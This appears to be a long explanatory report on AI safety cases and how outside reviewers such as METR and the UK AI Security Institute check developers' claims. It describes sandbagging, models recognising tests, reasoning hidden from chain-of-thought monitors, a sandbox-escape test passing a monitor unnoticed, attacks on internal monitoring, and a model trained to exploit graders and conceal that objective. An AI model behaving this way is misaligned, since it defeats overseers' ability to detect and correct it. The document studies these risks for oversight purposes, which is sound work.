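*Safety Cases* sorts those arguments into four kinds and explains them by comparing an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control), or does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of a security firm says it is safe (deference). The paper predicts that developers will rely on the four kinds in this order as AI becomes more powerful.

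In an inability argument, the developer's team tries to show that the model lacks the skills to cause a disaster. The team lists ways in which the model, or people using it, could cause one, then picks harmless "proxy tasks" that the model should be able to do if it could carry out any of these plans. For example, the team might test whether a model could support itself on the internet by seeing if it can open an account on a website that pays people for small jobs. The team also trains the model on human demonstrations of the task. If the model still fails, that is good evidence that it lacks the skill and doesn't just need a better prompt.

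A reviewer can rerun these tests without being as capable as the developer, because it is usually obvious whether a model has opened an account. It is harder to decide whether they are the right tests. The model might be able to cause the disaster without the proxy skill, or do the task in a way the demonstrations did not teach. A sufficiently advanced model might also sandbag (deliberately do badly on a test) or resist the training meant to bring out its abilities. *Safety Cases* accepts that any team will miss some threats, and recommends a margin of safety under which the model should fail even at easier versions of the tasks.

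That margin shrinks as models improve. The paper says inability arguments could be strong but doubts that they will work for AI that can automate half of all cognitive work in a large economy, measured by economic value. Such a system could probably earn enough money to keep itself running and copy itself, which is one of the abilities an inability argument has to rule out.

To check a control argument, a reviewer has to judge whether the developer's restrictions would stop the model from causing harm even if it tried its best to do so. This becomes harder once the model can find ways around the restrictions that neither the developer nor the reviewer has thought of.

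In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model won't try to cause a disaster, even if it could and nothing would stop it. The developer has to show that the model behaves well in a wide range of tests and will continue to do so in use. A reviewer can read samples of the model's behaviour, but it is hard to know how well they represent the rest.

A reviewer might not be able to check a safety argument, partly because tests can miss rare failures. Suppose that one conversation in 10 million sets off catastrophic behaviour. Testers who run a million conversations have about a 90% chance of never seeing it, but a model that has a billion conversations a month would do it about 100 times a month. The model might also be faking, behaving well only until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. *Safety Cases* describes two ways to address these problems. A developer could argue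 that only a model that was faking would cause a catastrophe, and then that this one is not faking. Or it could show that the model itself does not represent its actions as harmful. According to the paper, both approaches will probably need fundamental advances in research.

Trustworthiness arguments also depend on someone being able to recognise good behaviour. This becomes difficult when a system produces, for example, thousands of pages a day of specialised research that few experts can reliably assess. A reviewer could confirm that the pages were polite in tone and well organised without knowing whether the experiments they described were safe to run.

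At that point a developer might defer to other AI systems' judgment of whether the model is safe. Regulators already rely on human experts whose work they could not do themselves, and *Safety Cases* suggests that regulators could come to rely on AI advisers similarly. Somebody must first show that the advisers judge safety at least as well as the human decision-makers would, and that they consistently give their honest judgment.

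According to the 2024 paper, AI systems were then far from credible enough for this. A regulator could test an AI adviser on old cases with known outcomes, but an adviser that answers those honestly might not be honest about questions that no person can answer. The regulator therefore needs a trustworthiness argument for the adviser before trusting it. If the same company trained the adviser and the system under review by the same methods, they might share faults. Other aids, such as interpretability (the study of a model's internals), AI judges and debates between AIs, also need validation before a reviewer can rely on them.

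*Safety Cases* rates 16 example arguments on how practical, strong and applicable to very powerful AI they are, and none gets the top rating on every criterion. The three best overall are monitoring the system, reading the reasoning it writes down, and trying detection methods on test systems with known faults.

### Models that think without writing

Many recent language models write out a chain of thought, which is text that works through a problem before the answer. Reviewers can look for bad intentions in this text because it is in plain language. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommended this kind of monitoring alongside other methods, but warned that it might be fragile.

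In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that people's ability to monitor AI systems was weakening. Its summary of the findings, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), draws on the tests the institute runs on new models before their release. The full paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model were declining, some faster than the institute had expected.

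One test measured how difficult a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any working. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives difficulty as the time a strong competition student would need. Earlier models could solve problems that would take the student up to about 6 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use.

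The institute also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Even without safeguards, it refused to try in 64% of its runs, and the 45% excludes those runs. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

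These findings most weaken control arguments relying on a monitor that reads reasoning or watches actions. They also weaken trustworthiness arguments. Clean reasoning is decent evidence that a model isn't planning anything as difficult as a 40-minute problem if the model has to write out such problems to solve them, but it is much weaker evidence if the model can solve them silently. Some inability arguments are weaker too, because a developer can no longer assume that a model must write down moderately difficult plans to make them. An AI adviser that reaches its conclusions silently would also be harder to check.

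Despite these findings, AISI considers monitoring valuable where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires a lot of reasoning, and a 40-minute mathematics problem is short compared with many of the projects people fear. But AISI saw no sign that the trend would reverse on its own.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that the company's models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. It links models' growing ability to reason without writing out their steps to improvements in the basic training that teaches them to predict text, and to some changes in model design. Later training can also give a model more control over what it writes. OpenAI describes monitorability as "a core pillar" of its safety cases, and written reasoning has so far been one source of that monitorability.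 A regulator that accepted such a case would have good reason to ask for a new one a year later.

Formal proof is the exception, because a proof checker accepts a proof only if every written step is valid. This holds even if an AI found the proof through unwritten reasoning that nobody understands.

### How much a reviewer must take on trust

A reviewer who is less capable than the developer, or than the AI, can therefore check a good deal of a safety case, but the checks have limits:

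| Part of the case | The reviewer can check | The reviewer must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Every step, by running a proof checker | That the definitions and the world model fit reality |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | The scores, by running the tests again | That the model did its best and the tests cover the real threats |
| Restrictions on the model | That they are in place and stop known attacks | That a more capable model could not get round them |
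| Evidence of good behaviour | Samples that the reviewer can understand | Behaviour in untested situations, and work beyond the reviewer's expertise |
| Advice from another AI | Its record on questions with known answers | Its honesty and skill on the others |

A reviewer who has to take part of an argument on trust can still read a world model critically or ask why the developer chose certain tests, and may be right to be satisfied with the answers. But for the items in the right-hand column, the reviewer needs judgment about the subject itself, and checking the work is not much easier than producing it.

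A regulator can check some things it otherwise could not by inviting opponents. *Safety Cases* points out that reviewers often fail to notice what a safety argument has left out. It recommends that a separate team of experts write a "risk case" against the system, and that the regulator hear both sides, somewhat as a court does. The reviewer can then judge specific objections without having to think of them all. For example, few regulators could have invented the software that made GPT-4 Turbo so much better at exploiting security flaws, but a regulator could have watched an opposing team run it.

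This works only if the opponents are good enough. The paper suggests that regulators fund competent teams, so that at least as much expert effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case. Even then, the opponents may miss a real danger, so their finding none is reassuring only to the extent that they would probably have found one if it existed. If the system is better than any of them at finding ways to cause harm, the reviewer would have little reason to think they would have found it.

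## What outside reviewers found in developers' safety arguments

Since October 2025, outside reviewers have examined several of AI companies' arguments that their models are safe. None of the reviewers could block a model, but they did much of what a regulator would have to do. They read a developer's argument, looked for gaps and decided whether they believed the conclusion.

Most of the reviews concern Anthropic, which publishes risk reports arguing that the risk from its models is at a stated level, such as "very low". METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, has reviewed arguments from these reports five times. For one review it had only the report, and for another it spent eleven weeks inside the company.

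### Sabotage by Claude Opus 4

Anthropic wrote its first risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in 2025 as practice for duties it might later have under its own safety policy. It argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which were already in public use, posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means that a misaligned model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe.

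The company described nine ways this could happen. For example, a model might do safety research badly on purpose, hide weaknesses in code, corrupt the training data of later models or copy itself out of the company's computers. Anthropic then gave three general reasons not to expect any of them:

- Opus 4 was unreliable at complicated tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work.
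- It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during such tasks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes generous access. METR read the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team and samples of data from earlier tests. It gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, interviewed key employees and asked follow-up questions, including whether anyone at the company had blown the whistle about the report.

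The review improved the argument. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant problems and 17 minor ones. Anthropic then revised its report, and the final review lists 3 significant and 9 minor problems, some of them new. METR thought none of them serious enough to change the conclusion.

METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about reasoning that a model does not write down. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might act on bad goals more or less by instinct, without spelling them out, and that Anthropic's tests might not detect this. METR still thought this unlikely, because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had given no reason to expect it.

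Anthropic and METR also disagreed about sandbagging, in which a model pretends to be less capable than it is. Anthropic reasoned that a model would gain little from this, because people would then use it less and give it fewer chances to do harm. METR thought a misaligned model might gain by hiding its abilities and waiting for a better opportunity. Neither side could settle the question with data, since the answer depends on a hypothetical model's goals.

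METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, although its summary calls the risk "low" and its detailed assessment calls it "very low". The difference matters because Anthropic later moved its estimate of misalignment risk from one of these levels to the other. A regulator with a limit such as 1 in 100,000 would need to know which probabilities each phrase covers.

The review also relied on Anthropic's honesty. METR put many of its questions to the company's staff, and it acknowledged at the time that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

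### Opus 4.6 and a failed argument

In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* examined the same kind of claim about Claude Opus 4.6, the model that Apollo Research had declined to assess formally. Anthropic again shared an unredacted report. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments.

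METR's main doubt about the clean results of Anthropic's alignment tests was whether the tests would have caught a problem. The model might have behaved better in the tests because it recognised them as tests. METR also knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected that there might be more.

METR based some of its confidence on evidence outside Anthropic's argument. By the time of the review, people had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident or any dramatic new display of ability. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion without this evidence.

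Two months later METR rejected an Anthropic argument for the first time. The company had claimed that there was a very low risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this and gave several reasons:

- Anthropic relied on an internal survey about the model's use, but the survey was small, its questions were coarse and their framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also shown that people are bad at answering such questions accurately.
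- Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".
- The argument dealt with full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it.

METR accepted the original report's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the release. Its own tests indicated that the model could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one. From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

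If Anthropic had borne the burden of proof, its original argument would have failed and the model's release would have been delayed, even though METR eventually agreed that the risk was very low. Testers could have avoided part of the delay by running METR's tests before release, but the lack of public reports could count as evidence only after people had started using the model.

METR also reviewed a revised version of the argument. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of faster research. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company. A reader with only the published report could not have made the same judgment.

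### Reading the report without entering the company

Anthropic's next risk report, published in August 2026, covered February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report's security implications, notes that the report was 186 pages long and raised the company's rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also revised its view of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests. Someone who had read only the company's description of the filter would have had little chance of noticing the gap.

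METR reviewed Anthropic's misalignment argument using only the written report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or block its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

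The argument the reviewers were checking was much more complicated than the one in 2025. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment, several with subclaims. One is that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Another is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. The company itself listed important limitations: models might be better at covert action than it believes, their abilities might change suddenly as they grow, and they might recognise tests more often than it thinks.

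A reviewer can check from the text whether these claims together support the conclusion, but finding out whether a monitor catches bad behaviour requires seeing its results or attacking it. In a separate exercise in March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and, according to METR, found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported similar results from a three-week exercise at OpenAI. OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerabilities that affected working systems, but METR had not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

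Because the testers found working attacks, these short exercises gave much firmer results than three weeks without one would have.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's largest review began in August 2026 and examined how far AI was speeding up AI research, the issue it had said was missing in May. A company whose models help build better models may reach dangerous abilities before anyone has worked out how to control them.

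Anthropic's policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI accelerating AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company reaches it when two conditions hold. First, Anthropic observes or expects its models to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it is plausible that the cause is AI rather than, for example, faster growth in computing power.

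The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work. METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models itself.

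The access revealed that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

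METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. A reviewer who saw only the public version of the Risk Report would have had much less reason to think so.

METR also published its own estimate the same day. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most, but not all, of the team held this view, and METR would not have been surprised if the true factor had been 1.3 or 3.

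The public part of the evidence is a score that combines the results of many benchmarks. METR compared how quickly the score rose before and after October 2025, and got these results:

| Method | How many times faster than before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| Main analysis, allowing for uncertainty in each model's score | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

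Much of the spread comes from assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across the benchmark tasks. METR said most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. It also warned that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger than it was.

If a law had required Anthropic to stop once its progress doubled, neither Anthropic nor a critic could have shown from these scores alone whether it was below or above the limit, so whoever had the burden of proof would have lost. This is good evidence for the relocation objection, because METR still could not narrow the range much after eleven weeks with unusually good access. Anthropic's own researchers disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR guessed about 80%, with substantial uncertainty.

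METR still learned from its access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that adding recent internal models to the benchmark analysis raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He also says METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so what they saw inside the company apparently changed their minds.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read the published findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. The company had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said that it had now done so, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The threshold's wording allowed this, so the company did not have to wait for conclusive measurements.

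### Evidence that the public cannot see

Most of the evidence behind METR's conclusion is secret. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed a majority of what METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to list the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including estimates of progress in algorithms, forecasts for future models and details of what might slow the research down. METR wrote that readers therefore had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

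METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic withdrew this check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access to companies. This gives reviewers who work by invitation a reason to soften their criticism, even if they are unpaid.

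On November 27 the chair of a UK parliamentary committee, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the full report. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), because the redacted information was commercially sensitive. She said the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. She accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this "a trade-off".

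Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day that a company can withhold information from a publication and still show it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11 and wrote that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI developers put competition ahead of public safety.

A licensing authority would be in a stronger position than Byrne's committee because it would not need the company's goodwill. It could refuse the licence until it had seen the evidence. Anthropic's concern about competitors would still deserve some weight, since a secret is harder to keep when more people know it. METR had two security incidents in 2026, although it believes nobody obtained sensitive information. The risk of leaks is a reason for the authority to have good security and keep some evidence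 confidential, but not to decide without the evidence.

The redactions in November also differed from earlier ones. In 2025 METR found that Anthropic had removed relatively little from its report and had good reasons for the removals. At METR's suggestion, the company added a description of some of the missing information. A year later the most useful evidence was about how to build better models faster, which a company most wants to hide from its rivals. If this continues, the public will be able to check less of the argument as the subject becomes more important.

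### Google DeepMind's case that a model could not scheme

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming. The RobotCorp exercise later used it as a starting point. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) examines the original safety case. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in total.

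Unlike METR, the reviewers had very little contact with the developer. DeepMind explained what it meant by its main claim before the project began, and was able to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, they worked from public documents.

DeepMind's argument has two branches:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in.
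2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. It did not do well enough on harmless proxy tasks that test for them.

If both branches are right, the conclusion follows, and DeepMind does not have to prove the much harder claim that the model has good intentions. But reassuring test results support only the second branch. If a model can cause severe harm without much stealth, its poor performance on a stealth test is little evidence that it is safe.

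The reviewers therefore looked for cases in which someone had caused severe harm without stealth. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, causing an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

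At each company, a single bad change went through a trusted channel and the usual checks failed, without any deception. A misaligned model with access to such a channel might deliberately do the same damage with one change that looked like a mistake. The two incidents are also evidence against another DeepMind claim, that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm.

The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one, because Knight Capital's losses do not meet the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which is losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. DeepMind could also answer that companies install very many software changes and that disasters like these are rare. A model that made harmful changes at random would probably be caught before it caused one. But a model that was trying to do harm could choose when to act, and DeepMind's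 argument depends on severe harm being impossible without great stealth, not merely unlikely.

DeepMind gave little support for this important step in its argument. It labelled the evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph that drew an analogy between the model and human employees, with no worked examples or formal analysis. They discovered this by following the references, which required no special access or technical ability.

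The reviewers also found problems with what the safety case covered. DeepMind had not said how much harm counted as severe, and had written elsewhere that society should decide this. The reviewers could not tell whether "the model" included the tools and memory that people might connect to it. The case applied to internal use, but it was unclear whether that meant a research team or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide anything.

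The safety case also had no clear expiry date. It depended on the model lacking certain abilities, but DeepMind will be trying to build some of them because they are useful in a product. An assistant that understands its situation, for example, can do more for its users. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to specify which results would show that the case no longer held.

The team then wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments against the conclusion, and developed the three most promising. This resembles the risk case that *Safety Cases* recommends, and it made the reviewers look for dangers that the developer had not listed. For example, staff who relied too much on AI might let safety checks decay, and a later model might then exploit the weakened checks. The model might also cause severe harm by being unreliable, even if it were not misaligned.

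Two of the reviewers also weighed DeepMind's evidence with confirmation theory, a branch of philosophy that measures how much evidence should raise belief in a claim. They thought this made them examine the evidence more carefully, but they did not find the results directly useful. The team concluded that it had found important new problems, which affected what the safety case covered and how far anyone could use it to make a decision. The reviewers still praised DeepMind, which had published much more than most companies, for its clear argument, thoughtful tests and decision to publish both.

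### Testing the reviewers with planted faults

None of these reviews can show how often a reviewer accepts a false claim. METR agreed with most of Anthropic's conclusions and may have been right each time, but nobody knows the true level of risk. A regulator would need to know how reliable its reviewers are, and could test them by giving them a model with a deliberately planted fault.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from the automated graders that companies use in training, including by exploiting the graders' flaws. One supposed flaw was that graders scored recipes higher if they contained chocolate, so the model learned to add chocolate where it did not belong. It also learned to hide its objective when people asked about it. Four teams that did not know the objective then looked for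 worrying behaviour and tried to explain it.

Three teams could examine the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and did not find it. This strongly suggests that access affects what reviewers find. A regulator that can use a model only as a customer does may miss something that a team with more access would find.

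The experiment was small, however. At 95% confidence, three successes out of three are compatible with auditors missing as many as 63% of planted faults. The uncertainty is even greater because this calculation assumes the faults were independent, and all three teams examined the same model. The experiment also had no fault-free model for comparison, so it cannot show how often auditors raise false alarms.

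The strictest thresholds might allow a review to let through only about one dangerous model in 12,000. Under the rule, auditors would have to catch about 36,000 planted faults in a row to show that a review meets that standard. AI auditors could perhaps do that many trials, but the result would apply only to the kinds of fault that people know how to plant, and a fault that arises by accident in training may look quite different.

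Later studies have instead planted sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in some models and asked auditors to tell these from models that were simply weak. Auditors have not been able to do this reliably. People who see only a model's answers can mistake a good imitation of a weaker model for real weakness. Methods that examine the model's internals are more promising, but researchers have found ways to make them give wrong results too.

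A little extra training on correct answers has worked better, because a model that is hiding an ability tends to recover it quickly. The training can also improve a model that was not hiding anything, so a jump in scores does not prove sandbagging. This hardly matters for an inability argument, because the regulator needs to know what the model can do and can use the higher score either way. But the regulator needs permission to train the model and correct answers to train it on, and those answers may not exist for tasks that no person can do.

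Developers have started to use planted faults as evidence in their safety arguments. In its August report, Anthropic argued from its experience with deliberately harmful training that unnoticed, severe misalignment was "somewhat unlikely". That modest claim is fair for this kind of evidence.

### What a regulator could fix

A regulator with legal powers, enough staff and no need to please the company could have avoided many of the problems in these reviews. Others would remain:

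| Problem | What a regulator could do |
|---|---|
| The argument is unclear about what it covers | Send it back until the developer defines its terms |
| A survey is too small or contains errors | Demand a better survey and check the answers |
| The reviewer sees only a written report | Inspect internal data and test the safeguards |
| The company withholds evidence or cancels a check | Refuse approval until it cooperates |
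| The model recognises tests | Demand better tests, without knowing whether anyone can make them |
| The same data support very different estimates | Choose a cautious estimate, but not find out which is right |
| Nobody knows how often reviewers miss a danger | Measure it for planted faults, but not for unknown ones |

The first four problems are common and serious, and account for much of what METR and the DeepMind reviewers criticised. METR rejected Anthropic's February argument largely because of a weak survey and a gap in the reasoning. The DeepMind reviewers spent much of their effort on missing definitions and documents. A burden of proof would help in these cases because the developer would have to do better work before going ahead.

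The last three problems support the critics. More time might help, but only if researchers use it to invent better methods. The November assessment is the clearest example. METR's reviewers were competent and well informed, but they still considered anything from 1.3 to 3 unsurprising.

### Confidence that came after release

METR's first three reviews all drew on evidence from after people had started using the models. In 2025, Anthropic's evidence included the observed behaviour of models it had released. In March 2026, METR was more confident about Opus 4.6 because the model had been in public use for weeks. In May, later evidence led METR to agree where it would probably have disagreed. Under a rule that requires proof before release, developers could not use this kind of evidence about the model under review.

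How much it would lose depends on the danger. Weeks of use by large numbers of people can reveal common faults that no small team would find. But suppose that only half of dangerous models would cause noticeable trouble in their first month. A quiet month would then be twice as likely with a safe model as with a dangerous one, and would lower a 10% chance of danger to about 5%. A model that was waiting for a better opportunity would probably cause no trouble that month.

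A developer could instead point to the record of an earlier, similar model, as Anthropic did for one of the claims in its August report. This argument is reasonable when the new model differs only a little, but much weaker when behaviour changes sharply between versions, as seemed to happen with Claude Fable 5.2's response to signs that it was being tested.

Even months of public use without an incident also provide little evidence about Anthropic's internal use of its models, which worries the company most. In the August report, Anthropic judged catastrophic harm from outside use unlikely compared with harm from internal use, where a model may write code, run experiments and help train its successor. Outsiders would hear of a problem inside the company only if Anthropic noticed it and told them.

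## Whether approval regimes in other industries carry over

A company needs approval from people who did not design the product before it can operate a reactor, carry passengers in a new type of airliner or sell a new drug. According to *Certified Safe*, the US drug and aviation regulators use this approach successfully, and campaigners in AI ethics have called for an FDA for AI for similar reasons. But reviewers in those industries have advantages that a reviewer of a frontier AI model may lack, such as long records of past failures and products that change little after approval.

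### Calculating the risk from a reactor

A nuclear operator needs permission at several stages, from choosing the site to dismantling the plant. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) explains that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asks for "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of the public. The operator must identify what could go wrong, how likely it is and what would follow, and then show that several separate barriers stand between the radiation and the public.

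Reactor designs must also meet a numerical limit. Wasil and colleagues cite a requirement that damage to the reactor core happen less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can test a new reactor for that long, so engineers calculate the frequency of core damage from the failure rates of the parts, a method called probabilistic risk assessment.

Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and either of two backup pumps can then cool the core. If each pump fails 1 time in 100, independently of the other, core damage happens once in 10 million years. But if 1 break in 200 comes with a flood that disables both pumps, core damage happens about once in 200,000 years, or 50 times as often. A reviewer can compare the failure rates with maintenance records and ask what else might stop both pumps at once.

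The first large US study of this kind, in 1975, overlooked earthquakes and ageing equipment, and the NRC had moved away from it by early 1979. That March, a series of minor faults at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to a partial meltdown. The operators lacked the information and training to understand what was happening and turned off the plant's most important safety system. According to Guerra and Khlaaf, the 1975 study had rated this type of accident among the most likely. The NRC returned to the method, but regulators also began to examine how a plant trains and manages its staff.

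The industry's record is worse than the limit. Commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have melted down: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years. The comparison is a little unfair, because many of these reactors were old designs and a single tsunami caused three of the meltdowns. It knocked out backup power, much as the flood stops both pumps in the example. Still, nuclear regulators can compare their calculations with actual accidents, which nobody can yet do for catastrophes caused by AI.

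### Failure rates and delegated checks in aviation

Aviation regulators require that any failure likely to destroy an airliner be "extremely improbable", which they take to mean no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They based this limit largely on accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth caused by faults in the aircraft's own systems. They guessed that an aircraft might have 100 possible catastrophic faults and divided the rate for system faults, about one accident per 10 million hours, equally among them. The team in the RobotCorp exercise, by contrast, could not say where its 1-in-10,000 limit came from.

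The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do many of the checks on its behalf. The FAA's own staff concentrate on what they consider most important.

For software, the regulators require the manufacturer to follow a strict process rather than show a failure rate. The manufacturer must write down what each program has to do, connect every piece of code to one of these requirements, and test it thoroughly. This does not prove that the software is free of errors. Johnson and Butler report in *Design for Validation* that a British aviation official admitted nobody could fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which regulators had already certified.

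### Drug trials and thalidomide

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it tests the drug on animals, then on small groups of people, and then in larger trials that randomly assign patients to receive the drug or not. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients on a placebo die, compared with 150 of 1,000 on the drug. If the drug had no effect, a gap this large would appear in only about 3 of 1,000 such trials. A reviewer can check this result without knowing how the drug works, because random assignment makes the two groups similar and anyone can count deaths.

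A reviewer can also reject weak evidence of safety without knowing what harm a product causes. In 1960 a US company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Under the law at the time, a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, did not know that thalidomide caused birth defects, but she found the company's evidence of safety inadequate and repeatedly asked for more. Her requests kept the drug off the market until doctors abroad discovered the harm in late 1961. Thalidomide injured more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but few in the United States. In 1962 Congress required FDA approval before a drug could be sold and made companies prove that their drugs work.

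Kelsey's decision is probably the best historical argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer. But the evidence that she was right came from countries where people had already taken the drug. If every country had refused it, nobody would have been hurt, but regulators might not have learned for many years whether the refusal was right. Regulators who refuse an AI model might never find out whether they were right.

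### How much a clean test record proves

If a product goes through n independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. This is because a product that fails in a fraction p of trials has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of no failures in n trials, which equals 5% when p ≈ 3/n. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has liver failure, the drug probably causes it in fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. Lowering that bound to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 patients, or about 474,000 if one of them has liver failure.

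Drug regulators do not usually demand such large trials. They accept that approved drugs will have some rare side effects, watch for them afterwards, and can withdraw a drug that turns out to be dangerous. Even this follow-up is patchy. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had met only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research.

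An AI company could easily run 300,000 test conversations. But the 1-in-100,000 limit that Wasil and colleagues suggested for the worst risks is for the chance of a disaster, and a popular model has many conversations in which one could start. If a model has a billion conversations a month, keeping the monthly chance of a disaster below 1 in 100,000 requires fewer than one disaster per 100 trillion conversations. Showing this by testing alone would take about 300 trillion conversations without a failure.

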